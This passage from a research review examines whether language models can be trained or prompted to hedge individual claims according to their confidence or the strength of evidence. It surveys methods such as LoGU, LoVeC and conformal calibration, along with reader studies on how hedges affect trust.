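The register view and the ratings view are compatible, since raters may prefer plain answers because they expect an encyclopedic style. On either view, the tone can still mislead readers. Textbook authors can leave out whatever they can't support, so a plain sentence in a good textbook has usually passed some check. But a chatbot has to respond to whatever the user asks. If an athlete asks about caffeine and the contraceptive pill, the chatbot may answer in the style of a textbook even though no textbook author would have settled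 the question. Readers may not allow for this difference, since Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on Marvin's plain answers about as much as on its emphatic ones.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules do not call for an even tone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, told them to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. This mattered more when the model was less sure or a mistake would have worse consequences. It told models to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to give percentages only when asked. If a model was unsure about a large part of its response, it could add a qualifier near that part or at the end, though a qualifier at the end may be no more useful than a disclaimer.

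One of OpenAI's examples comes close to showing how well each claim is supported. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer attributes one reason to reports, introduces another with "might", and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states the reason as fact and one that dismisses the whole subject as speculation. OpenAI's list of causes of uncertainty includes gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information and unpredictable events, but not thin or conflicting research.

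OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested reverse the last two, scoring a confident wrong answer above a hedged one, which would remove the incentive to hedge. OpenAI may use better reward models, but it acknowledged that its products did not yet fully follow the document. The rules on uncertainty were also only guidelines, which the context of a conversation could override.

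Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, likewise asks them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are.

OpenAI has since revised its rules. It added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The October revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the new text with an earlier one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

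## Can models be made to mark uncertainty claim by claim?

Researchers have tried changing a model's instructions, its training and its finished answers. Most methods produce more hedges, and several place them better than the original model did. The methods are less good at hedging doubtful claims without also hedging or dropping sound ones. None uses the strength of the evidence to decide where to hedge.

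### Better prompts

Prompting is the easiest method and works with any chatbot. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) first tested 12 elaborate prompts, which included worked examples, a persona and a promised reward. It scored the answers with cMFG, which compares their wording with the model's own confidence. For each of five models, the best of these prompts scored at most 0.08 higher than a simple instruction to express uncertainty.

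They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write new instructions based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The best ones described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. The table gives cMFG on questions about mostly obscure people and works. A range means GPT-4o's and Claude's instructions scored differently.

| Model | Simple instruction | Hedge examples only | Hedge examples and metacognition |
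|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Across ten sets of questions, the full instructions raised a model's average score by up to 0.24 over the simple instruction, with little loss of accuracy. Human raters preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. The hedge examples alone account for between half and about four fifths of the gain in score, although Liu and colleagues call the metacognitive part crucial.

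These scores don't show that the hedges were in the right places. A model can reach 0.75 by hedging every claim to the same moderate degree, and no score in the table is higher. The raters' preference is also only indirect evidence, since people may like a hedged answer whether or not the hedge matches the model's confidence. The method may not help newer models much, since Gani and colleagues found that prompts of this kind made almost no difference to reasoning models.

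### Rewarding what a reader can predict

In 2024, Neil Band, Xuechen Li and colleagues introduced a form of training called linguistic calibration. A model writes a passage that may include phrases such as "I am 70% sure". A simulated reader then uses the passage to forecast the answers to related questions. The model gets a higher reward when the reader gives more probability to the correct answers.

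A confident error earns little reward because it leads the reader to a confident wrong forecast. Hedging everything also lowers the reward, because it makes the reader less sure of true claims. The model does best when it sounds certain of true claims and doubtful of false ones, as far as it can tell them apart. The reward depends on whether the claims are true, not on the model's confidence, although the method begins with confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes how the model first learns from summaries of several of its own answers, which reflect how far those answers agree.

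### Turning false claims into hedges

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds hedged training answers from a model's own mistakes. (Much of the same team later built UNCLE.) GPT-4o splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia or Google results. It then rewrites some of the false claims as admissions of doubt, such as "I am not sure when she was born", and reassembles the answer. It also writes a bad version that hedges the true claims instead of the false ones.

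The model first learns to imitate the good versions. It then learns from pairs of answers to prefer the good version to the original and the original to the bad one. This second stage is meant to stop it from hedging facts it has learned.

The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Mistral 7B before and after both stages. A hedge counts as warranted if it concerns a specific fact that the model gets wrong when asked about it directly.

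| Questions | Correct | Incorrect | Hedged after training | Hedges warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 80.7% |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 54.6% |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 61.8% |

In biographies, the share of unhedged claims that were correct rose from 38.8% to 65.4%. Each biography lost about 21 false claims but gained only about six hedges, so the model mostly dropped false claims rather than hedging them. That is still an improvement, but the reader doesn't learn what the model left out.

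The loss of correct claims was greater where the model had been more accurate to begin with. On LongFact, each answer lost on average 6.6 correct claims, almost a quarter of its total, and only 2.5 incorrect ones, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as preserving the amount of information. Many of the hedges were also unwarranted. In the UNCLE experiments, LoGU training likewise made Llama 3 8B hedge many facts it knew.

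The training made hedges more specific, and so more useful. Models that were only prompted to hedge often wrote that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, while trained models were more likely to write that they didn't know the person's date of birth.

The training may partly teach a model which kinds of fact models in general tend to get wrong. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on data built from Mistral's mistakes, 68.1% of its hedges in biographies were warranted, compared with 70.9% when they built the data from Llama's own mistakes. If Llama had mainly learned which facts it did not know itself, training on Mistral's mistakes should have worked much less well.

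Too many hedges also make answers worse to read. Human raters found the answers most helpful when the researchers aimed to hedge 20% of the claims in the training answers. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell noticeably.

### Matching the hedge to the samples

LoGU teaches a model whether to hedge, but not how strongly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* uses a graded scale and needs no correct answers for training. The researchers draw ten answers to each question and measure how often the other answers contradict each one. They then add a hedge that matches the result, using a table based on studies of how people interpret such words. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.10 or below gets "impossible", one between 0.40 and 0.55 gets "possible", one between 0.55 and 0.70 gets "likely", and one above 0.90 gets "certain". The model then trains on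 these hedged versions of its own answers.

cMFG rose from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 for the 13B version. Both scores are above 0.75, so they are better evidence of well-placed hedges than the prompting results. Tülu 3 8B reached only 0.71. The 13B model lost at most 3.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with an ordinary prompt, and scored almost as well on two other sets of trivia questions.

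A fixed scale also gives each hedge a stable meaning, which Liu and Cohan found lacking in models' own hedges. The choice of words for the scale hardly matters, since a second scale, running from "highly improbable" to "definite", gave a score of 0.80.

The result can sound strange, because few people would answer a question by naming someone they think is the wrong person. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained 13B model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. On the main test set, it labelled 54% of its answers impossible or almost impossible. These labels may be accurate, since it got only 22% of the questions right. Before training, when prompted to hedge, the model named John Henderson "according to IMDb", a website it had not consulted, and added that it couldn't be absolutely certain. The trained version is more honest, though "I don't know" would often serve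 the reader better.

At least 98% of the training answers contained a single claim, so this does not yet test hedging within an answer. The UNCLE experiments give reason for caution, because models that learned to hedge in short answers hedged much less in long ones. The method also matches hedging to the model's confidence rather than to the truth, so a model would learn to call a misconception certain if every sample repeated it.

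### A score after every sentence

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. An application could show the scores or turn them into hedges.

They use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a second copy of the model checks each sentence against reference pages, and training favours the answers with above-average rewards. Let $c$ be the stated score divided by 10 and $f$ the sentence's factuality, from 0 for false to 1 for true. The published code calculates the reward for a sentence roughly as follows:

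$$L=-f\ln c-(1-f)\ln(1-c)$$

$$r=\left[10\left(1-\frac{L}{6.91}\right)\right]^{1.5}+1.5f$$

$L$ measures how wrong the sentence's score was. The code replaces a $c$ of exactly 1 with 0.999999 (and 0 with 0.000001) to keep the logarithm finite. If the quantity in square brackets is negative, the code raises its absolute value to the power of 1.5 and then restores the minus sign.

Suppose a sentence is false, so $f$ is 0. If the model gives it a 9, $L$ is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30, which makes the bracket 6.67 and the reward 17.2. If the model gives it a 3, $L$ is 0.36 and the reward is 29.2. If the model gives it a 10, $L$ is 13.8, which makes the bracket negative and the reward −31.6.

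| Stated score | Reward if false | Reward if true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −31.6 | 33.1 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 25.2 |

Expressing doubt raises the reward for a false sentence and lowers it for a true one, whereas the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to penalise hedges in both cases. Most of the penalty for a false sentence applies only at complete certainty. Raising the confidence score from 9 to 10 adds less than one point to the reward if the sentence is true and subtracts almost 49 if it is false, so a 10 has a higher expected reward than a 9 only when the sentence has more than about a 98.5% chance of being true.

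Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on WildHallu and tested it on new WildHallu questions and two other sets. Each cell gives the rank correlation between confidence and factuality, then the calibration error. "Reinforcement learning" is the version described above, and "preference pairs" is a version that learns to prefer accurate scores to random ones. LUQ is an earlier method based on sampling consistency.

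| Method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.09 / 0.060 | 0.01 / 0.241 | 0.05 / 0.237 |
| LUQ | 0.57 / 0.215 | 0.64 / 0.295 | 0.63 / 0.232 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.63 / 0.082 | 0.69 / 0.111 | 0.63 / 0.051 |
| Preference pairs | 0.62 / 0.054 | 0.67 / 0.061 | 0.63 / 0.040 |

The untrained model's scores on WildHallu have a low calibration error but are hardly related to which sentences are true. After training, the scores are informative as well as calibrated. The trained models improve on LUQ mainly in calibration. They rank sentences only a little better, and no better on PopQA, but they are about 20 times faster because they don't need extra samples.

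It is less clear how well the scores separate true from false sentences within one answer. The correlations appear to combine sentences from many answers, so a model could do fairly well by giving high scores to familiar subjects and low scores to obscure ones. In one check that fits this explanation, the researchers had the model score a fixed text with its scores for earlier sentences hidden, and the correlation on WildHallu fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They suggest that an earlier score helps the model focus on the current sentence. But it may also give the model information about how well it knows the subject, or the model may simply do worse with an unfamiliar format.

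A score for a whole sentence also can't show a reader which of its claims to doubt.

### Rewriting the finished answer

A developer who can't retrain a model can edit its answers afterwards. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident a model is in an answer, correct the estimate using questions with known answers, and rewrite the answer to express the corrected level of confidence.

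To choose the wording, they collected hedges from three recent models and put each one into statements that nobody could check. Three small models, standing in for human readers, rated how confident each statement sounded. Each hedge therefore had a range of ratings, which let the system tell whether the simulated readers agreed on how confident it sounded. For a new answer, the system looks up the five hedges whose ratings best match the corrected confidence, and an editing model works them into the text.

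They tested the method on five open models and three question sets. It worked best when the confidence estimate came from agreement among 20 answers, reducing the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. When they fitted the correction on one set and used it on another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%.

Much of this apparently good transfer could come from a general lowering of tone. The correction applies the same two fitted numbers to every answer, so it can make all the answers sound less sure but does not normally change which one sounds surest. If models are overconfident on all three sets, a correction that tones down the answers on one set will help on the others. Yeh and colleagues attribute some of the transfer to errors that run in the same direction.

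The paper defines "faithfulness" as how little the truth would surprise a reader who relied on the wording, so both of its measures, unlike cMFG, compare wording with correctness. The system also gives each answer one level of confidence, so in a paragraph on caffeine, the receptor claim and the pill claim would get the same target. To give each claim its own target, a developer would have to split the answer and run the process on each claim, which would take a lot of compute if every claim needed its own set of samples.

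### Dropping a claim, or making it vaguer

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) proposed removing doubtful claims from an answer using conformal prediction, a technique that provides a statistical guarantee.

Suppose a developer has 99 answers in which people have marked every claim as true or false, along with a confidence score for each claim. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off score that would remove all of its false claims. The developer then sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th for new answers. If the new questions are like the old ones, a new answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after the system removes every claim that scores below the cut-off.

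The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the cut-off will then be high and the system will delete many true claims. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each answer separately or to new kinds of question. A developer who set the cut-off using biographies would have no guarantee for answers about sports nutrition.

Deleting a doubtful claim also hides the doubt. If the system removes the pill claim, the athlete doesn't learn that the question is open. If an answer contains only one claim, the system can only keep it or say nothing.

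Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make doubtful claims less specific. They sample 100 answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and start with the most common group. They then add similar answers one group at a time and write a vaguer claim to cover each larger set. For example, if a model most often answers that the performer Pepi Litman was born in Kyiv, the claim widens to a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to anywhere in Ukraine, which is the only true version. They use questions with known answers to determine how many of the samples a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy.

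Llama 3 8B was right more often than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, when its answers were vague enough. But a measure of how much new information the answers gave fell steadily as they became vaguer. The method requires many samples, but Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model to do the rewriting directly. This model raised the accuracy of claims from biographies, although its training examples were all answers to single questions.

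Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, train models to give vaguer answers when they are less confident. They ask a model 20 times when or where a famous person was born or died, and find the most precise answer that at least 16 of the samples share. If the samples give different days in 1879, the model learns to answer "1879". If they share nothing, it learns to say that it doesn't know. A vaguer answer has one advantage over a hedge like "Probably 10 March 1879", which doesn't tell the reader whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

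For dates, the researchers give 1 point for a correct day, less for a vaguer correct answer (about 0.54 for the year), 0 for no answer and −1 for an error. When the year is certain, naming the day therefore raises the expected score only if the day has more than a 77% chance of being right. The table gives average scores for dates. For the middle column, the researchers cut every more precise answer back to one level, such as the year, and picked the level that scored best after seeing the test results.

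| Model | Untrained | Same cut for all answers | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The middle column makes this a good test because it shows how much a model could gain by being equally vague about everything. Ministral and Qwen clearly did better than that baseline, so their training had taught them when to be vague. LFM only matched it, and Gemma, the largest model, did worse. Studies of hedging would benefit from a similar comparison.

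The benefits also varied on other kinds of question. All four models became more accurate on types of fact that were not in their training. Ellinger and Groh also ranked correct answers above refusals, and refusals above errors. By that ranking, the three smaller models did better than their untrained versions, but Gemma did worse. In most of the cases where Gemma did worse, the untrained model had declined to answer and the trained one gave a wrong answer. Training a model to find something safe to say can evidently make it answer too often.

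These experiments concern one fact at a time. Ellinger and Groh cite two other methods from 2026 that split long answers into claims and replace the doubtful ones with vaguer versions.

### What happens to a popular but weakly supported claim

All these methods could leave the caffeine gene claim as a flat statement, even though the evidence for it is thin. LoGU's fact-checker would find many pages that back the claim. If the model repeats the claim in every sample, training on matched hedges would teach it to write "certain", and Ellinger and Groh's rule would not make the claim vaguer. LoVeC and the rewriting system learn from answers marked for correctness, but nobody can yet mark this one.

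They would probably do better with the pill claim. Few texts mention it, so a model's samples may well differ on the timing. The resulting hedge would reflect the model's uncertainty and would happen to suit the evidence too. But the athlete would not learn from "possibly two hours" that nobody has tested the advice.

The transfer results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the methods would work for such claims. Nearly all the test questions, whether about birthplaces, films or school subjects, have answers that could be looked up in a reference work. A model can learn from these questions that it is often wrong about dates without learning anything about small trials.

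A developer could train a model to hedge each claim according to the strength of its evidence. The rewriting step in LoGU requires only a list of claims to hedge, so the developer could choose them using evidence grades from guideline panels instead of a fact-checker's verdicts. The rewritten claims could also describe the evidence, with phrases such as "a few small trials suggest". But the model might then learn which words tend to appear in weakly supported claims, as Tayebi Arasteh's classifier seems to have done, or do poorly on new subjects, as Igoe and colleagues' model did. A model trained on graded claims about heart drugs might hedge those well but still state the caffeine gene claim as a fact.

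## Do readers pick up hedges in the wording?

Training a model to hedge its doubtful claims helps only if readers notice the hedges and trust those claims less. People do this fairly well with each other. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) cites experiments in which people answering trivia questions expressed more doubt when they felt less sure, and listeners interpreted those signs accurately. Readers also respond to hedges from a chatbot, but most experiments have varied the tone of a whole answer and asked readers to judge it as a whole.

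### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers'

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in an answer with readers' confidence in it. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For the trivia questions, it was P(True), the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true.

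Each model then explained its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the main experiments, 301 participants in the United States judged 40 questions each.

ECE and AUROC both compare confidence with truth. The researchers calculated them from the model's confidence and again from the readers'. They call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

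| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the others. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, but on the trivia questions their calibration was almost as good as the model's.

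Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included more hard questions than usual to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. A reader who expected the model's usual accuracy would therefore look overconfident. This can't explain the low AUROC, because trusting every answer a little too much doesn't change how readers rank them.

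### Stronger hedges and longer explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a statement with no explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine.

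Readers' confidence rose each time the wording became more certain, for all three models. People can also distinguish finer degrees of certainty. Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on answers that began "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time.

The model was prompted to explain why it was not sure, so many of the doubtful versions contained reasons for doubt in addition to the hedge. One, about two colliding carts, ended by naming a different option as correct. Readers may have responded to these reasons as well as to the hedge.

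Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at judging the answers. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. If a chatbot spends four sentences on a doubtful claim and one on a settled claim, the doubtful claim may seem more credible than it should. But the experiment didn't test this directly, because it varied the length of whole explanations.

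The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the existing ratings in which the wording happened to fit, rather than showing matched explanations to new readers. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. The matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap (last column of the table).

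They picked the cut-offs that gave the best scores on these same ratings, which makes the result look better than it would with new readers. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, both better than with ordinary explanations.

Matched wording helped readers judge the models, but it didn't help them answer the exam questions. Participants in the exam experiments also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could learn from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

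### First-person and impersonal hedges

A hedge may be more useful to readers who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Copilot answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The table gives the researchers' estimates for each group.

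| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Results for impersonal hedges fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

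The hedges improved participants' accuracy even though the researchers had assigned them at random to right and wrong answers. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for an estimated 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. This may explain why accuracy rose here but not in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The group with no AI still did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

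Participants in the two hedged groups saw both hedged and unhedged answers, so their responses show whether people treat the two differently when they come from the same system.

| Result | First-person group: unhedged → hedged | Impersonal group: unhedged → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 79.5% → 73.4% | 84.7% → 70.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 92.2% → 89.2% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
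| Correct when the AI was wrong | 43.6% → 52.0% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

The drop in agreement was significant only for impersonal hedges, although first-person hedges had the clearer effect in the comparison between groups. Perhaps first-person hedges made people warier of everything the system wrote. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the impersonal group and 33.0% for the group that saw no hedges. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the figures come from an exploratory analysis of only four questions. Such general wariness would matter in a long answer, where a hedge should lower trust only in the claim it qualifies.

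Readers also gave different reasons for the AI's doubt depending on the kind of hedge they saw. When the researchers asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 51.5% of the impersonal group mentioned conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of the first-person group. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. So some readers take "it's not clear" to be about the evidence and "I'm not sure" to be about the model. A chatbot could use the first form when the evidence is weak and the second when its own confidence is low, although many readers would probably miss the distinction.

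Based on this experiment, Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

### Intrinsic, worded and perceived confidence

Readers may notice a hedge and still misjudge how confident the model is, for example when a model with a confidence of 0.90 writes "probably". Terranova and colleagues studied this problem in seven languages, using native speakers' ratings of how sure an AI seemed in 560 hedged answers. They scored the models' new hedges by finding similar phrases that people had already rated, and compared the scores with token probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages.

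On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedges and percentages. The models sometimes expressed confidence below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among the four options. Asking for a hedge also made the token probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.11 with an ordinary prompt and 0.28 when the prompt included examples of hedged answers.

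When the models had to answer without a list of options, the order changed, and hedges had a lower ECE (0.490) than token probabilities (0.537). Both scores are very poor, so a reader would learn little about an answer's accuracy from either. The researchers mostly compared each kind of confidence with correctness, so their results show that the kinds differ, but not by how much they typically differ for a single answer.

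Readers' interpretations also differed between languages. The average range they gave was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest expressions higher than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones lower. But GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so the phrases may have differed in strength.

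Only seven to ten people per language supplied the final ratings, after the researchers excluded anyone who gave very low ratings to strong expressions or very high ratings to weak ones. This removed one Japanese speaker, two Chinese speakers and three Hindi speakers. Some of those excluded may have been careless, but others may have interpreted the expressions unusually, so real readers could disagree more than these ratings show.

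### Disclaimers on a whole text

It is unclear how much disclaimers make readers doubt a text. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advisory texts about finance, health or AI systems. Each text had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated each text they saw from 1 to 5 on how much they trusted it, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, giving 378 sets of ratings in total.

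Average trust was 3.94. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.23 for small print, 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for bold print, and placement had no significant effect. However, they also gave an average rating of 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. They can't have been reporting the effect of a warning they hadn't seen, so the ratings are weak evidence of the disclaimer's effect in the other versions too.

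Todkar concludes that disclaimers can create overconfidence, but the paper doesn't compare trust in texts with and without a disclaimer. The conclusion rests mainly on written comments. One participant, for example, felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This is a plausible way for a disclaimer to backfire, but a few comments can't show how often this happens. Most participants were men, and most had a master's degree, so they may not respond as other readers would.

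### Do readers understand wording about evidence?

Health researchers have tested wording that describes the strength of evidence, which none of the chatbot experiments did. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) gave about 1,600 people in Germany one of eight summaries of research on Oroxil, an invented drug for tinnitus. One version read "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus", and another "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus". The two groups did not differ significantly in how effective they thought the drug was, although the answers they could choose from included "proven", "may possibly help" and "unclear".

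Other versions added that the pros and cons could not be fully judged, and gave one or more of three reasons: the trials were small, the company had not published all of them, or the participants had been exposed to loud noise at work and might not resemble other patients. The type of reason made no significant difference. Of the readers who saw all three reasons, 47% thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those who saw two, but the three-reason version did not differ significantly from a version with only one. Phrases such as "the trials include few slow metabolisers" may therefore influence readers less than a careful writer would hope.

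Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) had more encouraging results in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*. They analysed responses from 995 adults in the United States and Norway who had read a summary of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summary either described the uncertainty, in plain language or in GRADE's standard wording, or didn't mention it explicitly. The table gives the percentage of readers who correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was.

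| Wording | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit uncertainty | 21 | 42 |
| GRADE wording | 33 | 42 |
| Plain language | 37 | 53 |

Plain language also doubled the odds that readers recognised that the evidence was insufficient, but even with it, most of the American readers misjudged the uncertainty. The estimate for GRADE wording was too imprecise to show whether it helped. A chatbot that adopted GRADE's wording would at least use "may" consistently, but many people would not know what the word meant.

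The two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers asked readers different questions. Büchter and colleagues mainly asked how effective the treatment was, while Holst and colleagues asked readers how sure they were about its effect. A reader can understand that the evidence is weak and still think the drug probably works.

Holst and colleagues also cite two trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was good when the text didn't mention its quality. Telling them that the quality was low reduced their trust and made the treatment seem less effective. Readers of chatbot answers may likewise assume that unhedged claims are well supported.

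### Does a reader notice a change between two sentences?

None of these experiments directly tests whether readers notice when certainty changes within an answer. Some of the explanations Steyvers and colleagues used mixed hedged and confident wording. One began with "I am not completely sure" and ended by stating that the two carts "would indeed have the same velocity". But participants gave a single rating for the whole answer, so the results can't show which sentence they believed.

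Holst and colleagues came closer by asking separately about the benefits and harms described in one text. Plain language helped readers understand the uncertainty about benefits but made little difference to their understanding of harms, so readers may absorb one statement of uncertainty and miss another in the same text. However, the benefits and harms were both uncertain, and the researchers changed the wording for both at once. A clearer test would put a well-supported claim beside a weak one.

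In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of a long answer make readers suspicious. Twelve people who used chatbots daily each read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, all written by Qwen3-8B. They highlighted anything that seemed doubtful and explained why. Their reasons included very specific details, vague wording, too many details packed together and contradictions. One participant noticed that an object observed in 1054 was supposedly first detected in 1968. When participants knew little about a subject, they often doubted a whole passage without being able to pick out a particular claim.

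Mei and colleagues do not include hedges in their list of cues. This is only weak evidence that readers ignore hedges, because the researchers did not vary the hedging and the answers may have contained few hedges. It does suggest that a hedge would have to compete with other cues. Readers might distrust the advice to take caffeine two hours before a race because it is so precise, which would be useful here, but they might be just as suspicious of an exact figure from a large trial.

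Researchers could test this by moving a hedge from one claim to another in the same text and asking readers how sure they are of each claim. In the caffeine answer, one group would see the hedge on the pill claim, a second would see it on the receptor claim, and a third would see no hedge. If readers connect a hedge to its own claim, their confidence should fall only for that claim. Their confidence in the unhedged claims might even rise, because the plain wording would stand out. But the first-person hedge results in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggest that doubt about one answer can carry over to the next. If doubt also carries over between sentences, a warranted hedge on the pill claim would make readers doubt the receptor claim too.

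## Does showing confidence claim by claim help readers?

Developers can also add a coloured highlight, a score or a diagram to an answer without changing its wording. A highlight can mark one claim, or even one number, without making the sentence longer. Like a hedge, it helps only if it makes readers doubt the right claims, and estimates of a model's confidence in single claims are often poor. Results so far conflict. Highlights doubled people's accuracy in one experiment, but in another they made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

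### Highlights that fell on the errors

An early study of search found the largest benefit. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of cars and asked which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the last pair because the tool often gave one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. For that pair, 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search, but the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

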